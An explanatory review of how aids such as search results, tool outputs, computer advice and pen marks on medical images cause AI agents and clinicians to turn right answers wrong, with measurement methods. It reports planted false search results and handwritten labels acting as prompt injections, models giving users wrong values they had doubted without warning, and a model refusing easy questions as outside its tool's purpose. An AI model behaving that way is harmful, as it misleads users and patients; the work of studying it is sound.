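# How helpful annotations make AI agents confidently wrong, and how to find these errors before deployment

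## What an aid is and how it can cause errors

Developers seldom give an AI agent only a question. They also supply search results, notes, marked-up images or summaries, because such help usually raises the number of tasks the agent gets right. But it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models which animal first orbited the Earth, and all 14 named Laika, the dog that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The researchers then let the models search the web, but replaced Laika with Albert II in the results. Albert II was a monkey that the United States launched into space in 1949, but he did not orbit the Earth. Several of the models changed their answer to Albert II.

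An agent here is any system that takes in information and then decides or acts, such as a chatbot with a search tool, a program that repairs code, or a robot arm that works from a camera image. Sometimes the agent is a person, since much of the older research was done on students using flight simulators and doctors using prescribing software. An aid is anything that someone adds to the agent's input to help it judge or act. An overlay is a mask, box, arrow, path or piece of text drawn on an image before the agent sees it. Most other aids are text. Retrieval means fetching documents or search results and placing them in a model's input. A static analyser is a program that inspects code without running it and reports likely faults or guarantees. Coding agents also read instruction files, which explain how a project works and what rules to follow, and many agents read a summary when a document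 is too long to read in full.

In nearly all these cases, the agent could at least attempt the task without the aid. That attempt is the unaided baseline. An induced error occurs when the agent gets a task right without the aid but wrong with it.

### Repaired and broken tasks

Developers usually judge an aid by comparing average accuracy with and without it. For example, a hypothetical agent might get 700 of 1,000 tasks right alone and 780 right with an aid. Sorting the tasks by whether the agent succeeds alone and whether it succeeds with the aid gives a two-by-two table.

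| | Right with the aid | Wrong with the aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without the aid** | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| **Wrong without the aid** | 130 | 170 | 300 |
| **Total** | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The gain of 80 is 130 repaired tasks minus 50 broken ones. The 50 broken tasks are induced errors, 7.1% of the 700 tasks that the agent got right on its own. Nobody could find them from the averages, because the totals would still be 700 and 780 if the aid had repaired 80 tasks and broken none, or if it had repaired all 300 of the agent's failures and broken 220 of its successes. Filling in the table requires running the same tasks with and without the aid and comparing the answers task by task.

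Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReVision*, did this for Qwen3.5, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and produces text), on 11,572 questions about images. Web search and a code tool raised its overall accuracy from 57.81% to 60.13%, with gains on all six question sets. Yet 9.70% of the questions (about 1,120) went from right to wrong, or roughly one in six of those the model could answer without tools. Given the overall gain, about 12% of all the questions must have gone from wrong to right. Some of the changes from right to wrong are probably due to chance, because a model that samples its words can answer the same question differently on two runs without tools.

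The table predates language models. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), 26 British general practitioners each prescribed for 20 simulated cases, then saw computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time by design, and could change their prescriptions. Of the 520 prescriptions, 262 were right before the advice and 303 were right after it, with 68 repaired and 27 broken. Goddard calls a broken case a "negative consultation". Those 27 cases are 5.2% of all prescriptions, 10.3% of the prescriptions that were right to begin with, and 17.3% of the cases in which the advice was wrong. These percentages are easy to confuse when they are reported without their denominators.

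The most important denominator for induced errors is the number of tasks the agent gets right without the aid, because those are the only tasks where the aid can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of notes that agents store and reuse, points out that the share of cases harmed in its own comparisons depends on how accurate the agent was to start with. For example, if an agent gets only 200 of 1,000 tasks right alone and an aid makes it fail 50 of those, it loses a quarter of its correct answers. Measured against all 1,000 tasks, the harm is just 5%, which makes the agent look more robust than it is.

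The table describes aids as they normally occur, mostly right and occasionally wrong. To learn how an agent treats a bad aid, researchers often plant one, as with Albert II. The adoption rate is how often the planted content appears in the final answer once it has reached the agent. A high adoption rate alone is weak evidence of bad judgement, since an agent that does not know the answer has good reason to rely on a search result. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on only the tasks the agent answers correctly without the aid (in their case, on at least two of three tries). For example, suppose researchers plant a wrong answer in each of 100 tasks, 60 of which the agent can do alone. If the agent repeats the planted answer on 30 of the 40 tasks it cannot do alone and 20 of the 60 it can, the adoption rate is 50% and the override rate is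 33%.

An override rate doesn't predict how often errors will occur in daily use, because it doesn't account for how often the aid is wrong. If a search tool gives misleading results on 2% of tasks and the override rate is 50%, the tool will cause errors on about 1% of the tasks the agent would have gotten right without it.

### Four routes to harm

That sum covers only aids with false content. An aid with no false statements can also cause errors, so checking aids for accuracy will not catch all of them.

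**The aid is wrong and the agent follows it.** Albert II is a clear example. The false content may be a false alarm, which wrongly claims that something is unsafe, missing or broken, or a false assurance, which wrongly claims that something is safe, present or already checked. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested whether poor search tools explain the harm by using a retrieval system that could return exactly the pages holding the answer. With faithful results, the agent did much better than before, but with shuffled results it still did far worse than with no feedback at all. A better search engine makes good results more valuable but does little to help the agent when the results are bad.

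**The aid is correct but incomplete, and the agent assumes that no warning means no problem.** *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. One group also had an automated monitor that prompted them when something needed a response. Students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. But on six events the monitor gave no prompt, and those students missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for students without a monitor. Both groups could see the gauges. More accurate prompts would not have helped with these six events, because the monitor gave none.

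Researchers who study people call what happens on both of these routes automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the idea came from aviation research and later reached medicine. An error of commission is acting on an aid's wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing something because the aid did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) applies these terms to software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A doctor makes an error of commission by withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert, and an error of omission by letting a harmful medicine through because no alert appeared. Skitka's students made both kinds of error. When the monitor gave six wrong prompts, they followed 3.92 of them on average, although the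 experimenters had told them that the monitor could err and the gauges could not.

The same terms apply to AI agents as long as they describe behaviour. We can count the errors without knowing whether anything inside a language model resembles a pilot's trust in an autopilot.

**The aid is right but displaces the agent's own reasoning.** In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, the reasoning a model wrote between actions became 60.5% to 89.8% shorter once it had tools. This is consistent with the model relying on what it fetched and looking less closely at the picture, but Pan and colleagues note that shorter reasoning alone does not show why an answer was wrong.

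Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Get in the Way* that merely offering a model a tool can cause errors. They asked six models from 2024 and 2025 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, first without a tool and then with a related but unnecessary one. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could name an anemometer without tools, but when offered a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, yet it called its tools in only 7.8% of trials, so bad tool output cannot account for a fall that large. The more likely explanation, which Paturi and colleagues favour, is that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer, though two of the six hardly changed.

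Here too, gains and losses partly cancelled out in the averages. When the conversation already contained one successful use of the tool, 410 of the 1,056 lost answers were recovered, but 232 answers that had survived the addition of the tool were lost.

**The agent learned in training to respond to the aid instead of the thing it marks.** Suppose doctors draw ink around moles that worry them, and a developer trains a model on their photographs. Ink is more common around cancerous moles in those photographs, so the model can score well by detecting ink. It will then flag a harmless mole with a pen line beside it and may miss a dangerous one with no ink, even though none of the ink was false. Simply comparing results with and without the aid will also overstate its usefulness, because a model that depends on the mark does badly without it. A fair comparison needs to include marks on the wrong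 things as well as no marks.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Agents can state how confident they are in an answer, and people use that figure to decide what to check. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. An agent that gives 80% confidence on each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 80 are right. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. If a search tool then raises the number of right answers to 70 and the stated confidence to 95%, accuracy improves by 10 points but calibration gets worse, because the gap grows from 20 points to 25.

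Agents tend to start out overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods of getting agents to state their confidence, and all three produced figures higher than the actual success rate. The study attributes this to agents' tendency to justify actions they have already committed to. The figures were still somewhat useful for ranking answers by how doubtful they were, but they could not be read as probabilities.

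An aid can therefore do harm even when it doesn't change the agent's answer. For example, an agent might give the wrong birthplace for a painter at 55% confidence, in a system that sends every answer below 70% to a human, who catches the mistake. Given search results, the agent names the same wrong town at 90% confidence, and the answer goes out without review. This is not an induced error, since the agent was wrong anyway, and the two-by-two table still counts the task as wrong both with and without the aid.

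Detecting this requires another measure, the mean confidence on wrong answers, which is the average confidence an agent states when its answer is wrong. Comparing this average with and without an aid can mislead, because the aid repairs some tasks and breaks others, so the two averages cover different questions. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only questions that a model got wrong in all three settings tested: without tools, with tools after simple instructions, and with tools after training to use them. This excludes both repaired and broken tasks, so any remaining rise is extra confidence in errors the agent would have made with or without the aid.

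### When an aid is still worth having

Induced errors are rarely a reason to discard an aid. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in crowded images, tools repaired 129 questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and broke 15. Few people would give up 129 repaired questions to avoid 15 broken ones. The tradeoff is less clear for the invented agent in the table, with 130 tasks repaired and 50 broken. Its aid is worth having if every task matters equally, but does more harm than good, despite raising the average score, if breaking a task does more than 2.6 times as much harm as repairing one does good.

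It is therefore useful to ask how many tasks an aid breaks, which tasks they are, and how visible the errors are. Fifty broken tasks scattered over a thousand routine queries are a nuisance, but if all fifty involved patients with a drug allergy, that would be a reason to stop using the aid. Visibility may be the hardest of the three to rely on. Yang and colleagues found models that questioned a tool's output in their written reasoning, sometimes even stating the correct value, and then gave the user the wrong one, usually without a warning.

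## Clinicians who follow wrong computer advice

Doctors worked with fallible computer advice long before language models had search tools. Clinical decision support is software that advises on a particular patient, for example by suggesting a diagnosis or marking a suspicious spot on an X-ray. The doctor still makes the decision, so researchers can compare what doctors do with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. In a review of 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields, Goddard found that most such systems improve average performance.

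### Heart traces and the 26% figure

Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines record the heart's electrical activity and often supply their own interpretation, which is sometimes wrong. In a 2003 experiment by Tsai and colleagues, covered in Goddard's review, 30 physicians read ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation. On the ECGs that the computer had misread, they were right in 102 of 180 readings without the interpretation (56.7%) and in 87 of 180 with it (48.3%). The study was small, so a difference of this size could still be due to chance.

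Wrong readings can also affect treatment. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) heard a short case, read an ECG and decided how to treat the patient. According to Goddard, 17 of the 56 residents who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who saw no reading.

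Papers on automation bias often quote an estimate, based partly on both experiments, that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits it to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, but it comes from the earlier systematic review in Goddard's thesis, a version of which she published with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt in 2012. She pooled the two experiments with a 1995 ECG study by Hillson and a 2006 study by Sowan, in which nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

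| Study | Wrong decisions with wrong advice | Wrong decisions without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson (1995), ECGs | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai (2003), ECGs | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan (2006), infusion orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern (2009), ECGs | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| **All four** | **231 of 427 (54%)** | **172 of 407 (42%)** |

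The 26% is a relative increase. In absolute terms, about 42 of every 100 decisions were wrong without advice and 54 with wrong advice, so bad advice added about 12 errors per 100 decisions. The 26% excludes cases where the same systems gave correct advice.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Goddard calls the analysis "small, indicative" and gives a range of 11% to 44%. The analysis includes 112 and 98 decisions from the 2009 study, twice that study's 56 and 49 residents, so it seems to count each resident twice. Tsai's 30 physicians made a total of 360 readings. Decisions by the same person are not independent, and a calculation that allowed for this would probably give a wider range.

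Goddard treats switches from a right answer to a wrong one as the clearest measure of automation bias, and found four studies that reported them, in 6% to 11% of cases. One was a 2005 study by Westbrook of clinicians who looked up answers in an online system. Correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, but 7% of cases went from right to wrong, about a quarter of those the clinicians had right before they searched.

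Evidence from ordinary practice is rarer, because researchers don't deliberately give doctors wrong advice about real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reviewed primary care records from one Swedish region. Among 988 patients whom ECG software had diagnosed with either of these heart rhythm disorders, the diagnosis was false in 89. Doctors left 36 of the 89 uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs that they did not need. We don't know how the same doctors would have read those ECGs without the software, so we can't attribute all 36 errors to it. But the study does show that a false diagnosis from software can lead to unnecessary treatment, even when 91% of its diagnoses of these disorders are correct.

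### Mammograms

Computer-aided detection software puts marks, called prompts, on features of a mammogram that might be cancer, so that the reader does not overlook them. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) point out in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* that the software can miss a cancer and still prompt something harmless elsewhere. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), 20 readers judged 60 cases with the software's output, and another 19 judged the same cases without it. Half of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had got wrong. The readers with the software found a smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers that it had not correctly marked. These are errors of omission, like those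 Skitka's students made when their monitor gave no prompt.

The two groups were different people, so some of the gap could reflect who was in each. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, avoided this problem by testing the same ten readers twice. All ten worked for the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers (about ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

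Readers did better with the AI even on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, against 21% when working alone. One possible reason is that each prompt came with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. On one healthy mammogram, where the scores were 35 at most, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The study advises vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. But it also warns against just showing more prompts, because cases with four or more took a median of 34 seconds to read, against 25 seconds for cases with none.

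Eye-tracking showed that, on the cases the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47 times per second) and for slightly less time (0.54 against 0.56 seconds). This fits the idea that readers look less carefully at unmarked images, although such small differences seem unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

An aid that gives a verdict on every case can also produce errors of commission. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

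| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are the most dramatic in the literature on clinicians, but they don't show how many right answers the suggestions overturned, because Dratsch and colleagues did not test radiologists without the AI. They acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the very experienced group would have rated 70% of mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions added 12 points and wrong ones removed 25. If they would have rated 55% correctly, the figures would be 27 and 10. The researchers also chose to make 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, so the study can't show how often a real product would mislead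 anyone.

### Tumour-cell estimates

Rosbach and colleagues asked for a number instead of a category, so they could measure how far advice shifted an expert's answer as well as whether it changed a decision. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. This task is routine and difficult. Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells (25% for direct DNA sequencing), and a sample below that can give a false negative.

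Each participant first made the estimates alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI model's estimates on screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector with no planted errors. It was accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

On average the AI helped, reducing participants' mean error from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it. But when participants crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they ended up wrong more often than right. They crossed it in 67 of the 560 aided judgements, correcting a wrong judgement in 29 and overturning a right one in 38. These 38 cases give the study's headline rate of 7%.

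When participants changed sides to follow the AI, they made a right judgement wrong more often than they corrected a wrong one, even though their estimates had become more accurate on average. This is possible because an estimate that moves from 60% to 50% when the truth is 45% is much better but changes no decision, while a slip from 24% to 26% may make a right decision wrong. The 7% is a share of all aided judgements, so the share of initially right judgements that participants overturned must be higher. No group did the task twice without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart.

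The study also measured anchoring, which is the pull that a number exerts on later estimates. A common measure is the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI suggest 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, her final estimate is off by half as much as the AI's but is still on the wrong side of the threshold.

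The average weight in the study was 0.51, but the study used a version of the formula that ignores direction. Someone who moved from 20% down to 10% after seeing a suggestion of 40% would score 0.25, as if she had partly agreed with it. A statistical model of the final estimates is better evidence, and in that model the participants' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

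That weight is not necessarily too high, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats a weight of about 0.5 as rational for well-meant, independent advice. The experts could partly tell good advice from bad, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own. More worryingly, they still gave it a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth, so bad advice also influenced their answers.

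Overturned judgements were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.79 points with the countdown, compared with 19.42 without it. This difference is tentative because there were only 19 cases in each condition. Participants also relied on the AI more under time pressure.

Confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when people could see the AI's estimates. Accuracy also improved, so some of the increase was justified. However, people relied more on the AI in the judgements where they felt more confident with it, so a confident answer given with the AI's help did not show that the expert had reached it independently.

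### Whether experience or explanations protect people

Experience helped in both studies that compared experience levels, but it did not fully protect clinicians. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still did far worse than when it was right. Among the pathology experts, reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or 0.18 from the least to the most experienced.

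Part of the explanation may be that experienced people more often know the right answer themselves. According to Goddard's review, inexperienced users tend to gain the most from decision support, so they would also lose the most if it were withheld. Experience with the aid itself may have a different effect, since one study in the review found that people monitored a system less well as they became familiar with it.

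The evidence that explanations help is much weaker. The interface that Dratsch and colleagues used could display a heat map of the AI's supposed evaluation, and the pathology tool justified its estimate by showing the cells it had detected along with example images. People still followed wrong advice in both experiments. Neither experiment compared the same advice with and without the explanation, so we can't tell whether explanations reduced the harm or added to it. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the pathology tool's explanations may have increased reliance, because explanations tend to build trust. However, Goddard found one study in which people relied on an aid more appropriately after learning how it reasoned.

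Dratsch suggests two other safeguards in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. One is to show users how confident the system is in each output. Goddard's review includes one experiment that supports this, in which a confidence level that changed with each piece of advice worked better than a single figure for the whole system. The other is to make users feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for this in the review is mixed. Two studies found that imposing accountability made people more vigilant, and a third found no effect. People in the third study who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but that finding is hard to turn into a policy.

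### Deciding before seeing the advice

Because advice can pull people towards it, they might do better if they commit to an answer before seeing it. Laboratory experiments on searching images for rare targets, a task that resembles breast screening, support this. People who searched an image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer targets overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms.

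Committing to an answer first is only a partial defence. The general practitioners in Goddard's own experiment prescribed before seeing any advice, and they still changed about one in ten of their correct prescriptions to wrong ones. But the procedure does guarantee a record of the first answer, so someone can later tell which errors the advice caused.

Deciding before seeing the advice also has drawbacks. The doctor has to make two decisions instead of one, which matters in a clinic that bought the software to save time. A person who has committed to an answer may also stick to it when the advice is right. The same general practitioners corrected only about a quarter of their wrong prescriptions, although most of the advice was right. The pathology experts also seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was correct. Neither study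 had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Showing help only on request avoids forcing a second decision on people, but they may rarely ask. In the same laboratory experiments, people who could request the marks did so in only 34% of trials. Whether to wait for a request is also unsettled for real mammograms. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers and colleagues, who found that AI support changes where radiologists look, are comparing support shown when the reader opens the images with support shown only on request.

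### Which findings might apply to AI agents

Some reasons people miss a computer's errors have no clear counterpart in a language model. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. A model does not get tired, and it does not build up trust in a tool over months of use unless training or stored notes give it something similar.

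But fatigue and hurry don't fully explain why people follow wrong advice. The pathology experts overturned right judgements just as often without the countdown as with it. People also tend to give an aid's output weight because of where it came from. Goddard thinks misplaced trust may be the strongest cause of overreliance, and her review includes evidence that people rely more on an aid they believe to be an expert system. An AI agent could also give a source too much weight if its training had taught it that tool results are usually correct, or if its instructions called the source authoritative. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same false statement under different labels.

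AI agents may also share people's tendency to treat a lack of warnings as a sign that nothing is wrong. The effect in people is reportedly strongest when the computer labels a case normal, and the NHS readers did worst with the AI on cancers it had missed. A coding agent that receives an empty list of warnings is in much the same position.

Language models now also give doctors advice, in fluent prose instead of marks and scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such prose sounds too certain and so makes automation bias more likely, but it found no study that tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. The trial extends the older findings to language models, but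 it is still unknown whether fluent prose misleads doctors more than a printed ECG reading does.

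## Labels and pen marks on medical images read by AI models

Pathologists often write on the glass slides that hold tissue samples, for example to circle a tumour for a colleague or to note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. When a laboratory scans the slide, the ink becomes part of the image that an AI model receives. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, preprint December 2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025) tested whether such notes change a model's diagnosis.

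Pen marks are common on pathology slides. In nine sets of slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research archive, the share with marks ranged from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. At five German pathology institutes, 18.1% of slides had marks, and two thirds of those had readable text.

### True and false labels on the same slides

The researchers tested three general-purpose vision-language models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They showed the models each slide with no label, with a true label and with a false label. On 42 slides the label was a short handwritten note. The models had to judge the stage of 14 bowel cancers (how far they had grown), count the cancerous lymph nodes in 13 samples from breast cancer patients, and identify the mutation in 15 thyroid cancers. Every false stage or node count was at least two steps from the truth.

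On another 30 slides, the models had to choose which of five organs a cancer came from. The researchers added the logo of an invented hospital to the corner of these slides, rather than a written diagnosis. The logo was for either a "National Ovarian Cancer Center" or a "National Prostate Cancer Center". Each model judged every version of all 72 slides three times under two sets of instructions, for a total of 3,888 observations.

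| Model | No note | True note | False note | No logo | Matching logo | Wrong logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 44% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 90% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 84% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 0% |

These are the shares of correct answers under the original instructions. The "no note" figures are averages across the three tasks, weighted by the number of slides in each.

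When slides carried false labels, the models misdiagnosed almost all the ones they could diagnose correctly without labels. Clinicians who receive wrong advice usually keep at least some of their correct answers. The models' weak performance on unlabeled slides can't fully explain this result, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the thyroid mutation correctly 93% of the time without a label and still followed the false labels.

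Clusmann and colleagues acknowledge that handwritten diagnoses are more often right than wrong, so an unsure model has good reason to rely on them. It has less reason to rely on the logos, which only name a hospital. The usual accuracy of notes also doesn't explain why the models so rarely pointed out a conflict, even though the researchers had asked them to flag anything suspicious or contradictory. The models flagged false notes significantly more often than unmarked slides only in the thyroid task.

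The second set of instructions told the models to focus only on the tissue, because labels and watermarks could be misleading. This hardly helped. Across notes and logos together, accuracy with false labels stayed at 0% for GPT-4o and rose slightly for Claude 3 Opus (from 4.2% to 4.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 2.8% to 6.5%), but neither increase was statistically significant. If the instruction had worked, it should also have lowered accuracy on slides with true labels, since the models would have had to rely on their own weaker reading of the tissue. Instead, GPT-4o's accuracy on those slides rose from 91% to 100%.

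Pathologists write these notes on slides as routine work. Clusmann and colleagues call them "incidental prompt injections", meaning text that changes a model's output although nobody wrote it for that purpose.

The study used only 72 slides, and none of the three models had special training in pathology. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, an announcement from EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden institute that co-led the work, says models with such training are presumably less prone to the error. The study didn't test this.

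### High scores from reading the answer

A correct label doesn't cause wrong answers, but it can mislead the people evaluating the model. GPT-4o chose the right organ for 18% of the slides without a logo, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and for 100% of the slides with the matching logo. An evaluator who had only the slides with matching logos would conclude that it recognises these cancers perfectly, even though it may hardly recognise them at all.

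Notes on slides can inflate a model's test score because hospitals tend to test models on old cases. An archived slide may carry a note of the pathologist's conclusion, which a new slide does not yet have. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 archived slides, 120 of which have the answer written on them. The model reads all 120 answers and gets 44% of the other 880 slides right, or about 387. It scores 51% on the test but will get only 44% of new slides right. The 12% of slides with answers in this example is close to the share of German slides with any readable text, though much of that text would not give away the answer.

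Marks other than words also inflate scores. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of shortcuts in medical image questions, lists arrows pointing at the abnormality, circles around it, coloured highlights, and crops that centre the only abnormal area. It advises removing arrows, unless reading marked regions is part of the task, and then checking that the image still supports the question.

Removing the label shows how well a model does without it, but the model can still answer correctly without using signs of the disease. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the disease instead, in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They took 219 images with a visible abnormality, such as a polyp or a breast tumour, and used editing software to replace it with plausible healthy tissue. They asked the same yes/no question about the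 original and the edited image. Nine commercial models answered correctly on 82.9% to 88.8% of the originals, but still reported the abnormality on 41.1% to 61.6% of the edited images.

A model might also answer "absent" simply because it detects editing. To rule this out, the researchers made a control version of each image, in which the same software filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the abnormality alone. They then calculated:

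*evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images answered "absent" or referred − share of control images answered "absent" or referred*

"Referred" means that the model passed the case on instead of deciding. The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer or that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit, and 1 for a model that depends entirely on the abnormality. The nine models scored between 0.269 and 0.470, so they used the abnormality to some extent but often answered without it. They never reported a finding on a blank image, which suggests that other parts of the picture influenced their answers.

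Automatic erasure sometimes leaves traces of disease, so some of these answers counted as wrong may be defensible. Specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures they checked. On those 20, the nine models still reported the abnormality 43.3% of the time (uncertainty range 31.7% to 56.1%).

The problem persists in recent models. On a separate set of images, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still reported between 31.5% and 42.3% of the abnormalities that had been erased. A small model that Gurram and colleagues trained on edited images reported only 8.3% of them, but it also recognised only 47.6% of the real abnormalities, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

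Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, obtained a similar result with brain scans from 90 patients. The models had to say whether a tumour had begun in the brain or spread there, or answer "unsure". Each scan was a stack of images, and the researchers removed every image that showed tumour or swelling. On scans taken with a contrast agent, GPT-5.4 still named a tumour type in 26.7% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 58.9% and MedGemma-27B in 76.1%. A neuroradiologist who reviewed 30 of the reduced scans answered "unsure" for all 30.

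MedGemma, the only one of the four models in that study with special medical training, was the least stable when the wording changed. Reversing the order in which the instructions named the two diagnoses changed its answer on 67.8% of one type of scan, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.4. This result is a reason not to assume that medical training makes a model ignore irrelevant text, although reordering the diagnoses is different from putting a false label on a slide.

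### A skin-cancer classifier that responded to ink

Before surgeons remove a suspicious mole, they mark the skin around it with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how this ink affected a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The classifier had learned from more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths. For each image, it returned a probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

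The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the ink out of the marked images so that the growth filled the frame.

| Image | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

Ink produced 41 more false alarms and one more detected melanoma. The classifier did better on the cropped images than on the ones that had never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may also have removed other distracting features or made the growth appear larger in the image.

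The ink raised the melanoma scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, so the classifier could still rank melanomas above harmless moles fairly well. Its score on a common measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The lower figure comes from a set in which every growth had ink. In a clinic where only some do, a harmless mole with ink could more easily outrank a melanoma without it.

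Winkler and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned this response from training images in which ink was more common around melanomas. Their heat maps also linked the ink to the false alarms, but the researchers didn't trace the effect to particular training images.

### Why ink and written words need different tests

Marks near the tissue misled both the skin classifier and the slide-reading models, but for different reasons. The classifier could not read. Ink raised its melanoma score whatever the surgeon meant by it, and presumably would have done so even if the ink had spelled "harmless". In the slide study, handwriting in the same style raised accuracy when what it said was true and drastically reduced accuracy when it was false, so the answers depended on what the words said. Saying that a model believes visible text means only that its answer follows what the text asserts.

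The distinction is not absolute, because a vision-language model also learned to respond to text in training. Clusmann and colleagues compare their result to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. However, the classifier's shortcut linked one kind of mark to one diagnosis, while a model that has learned to rely on written text in general can follow a label it has never seen before, about any diagnosis.

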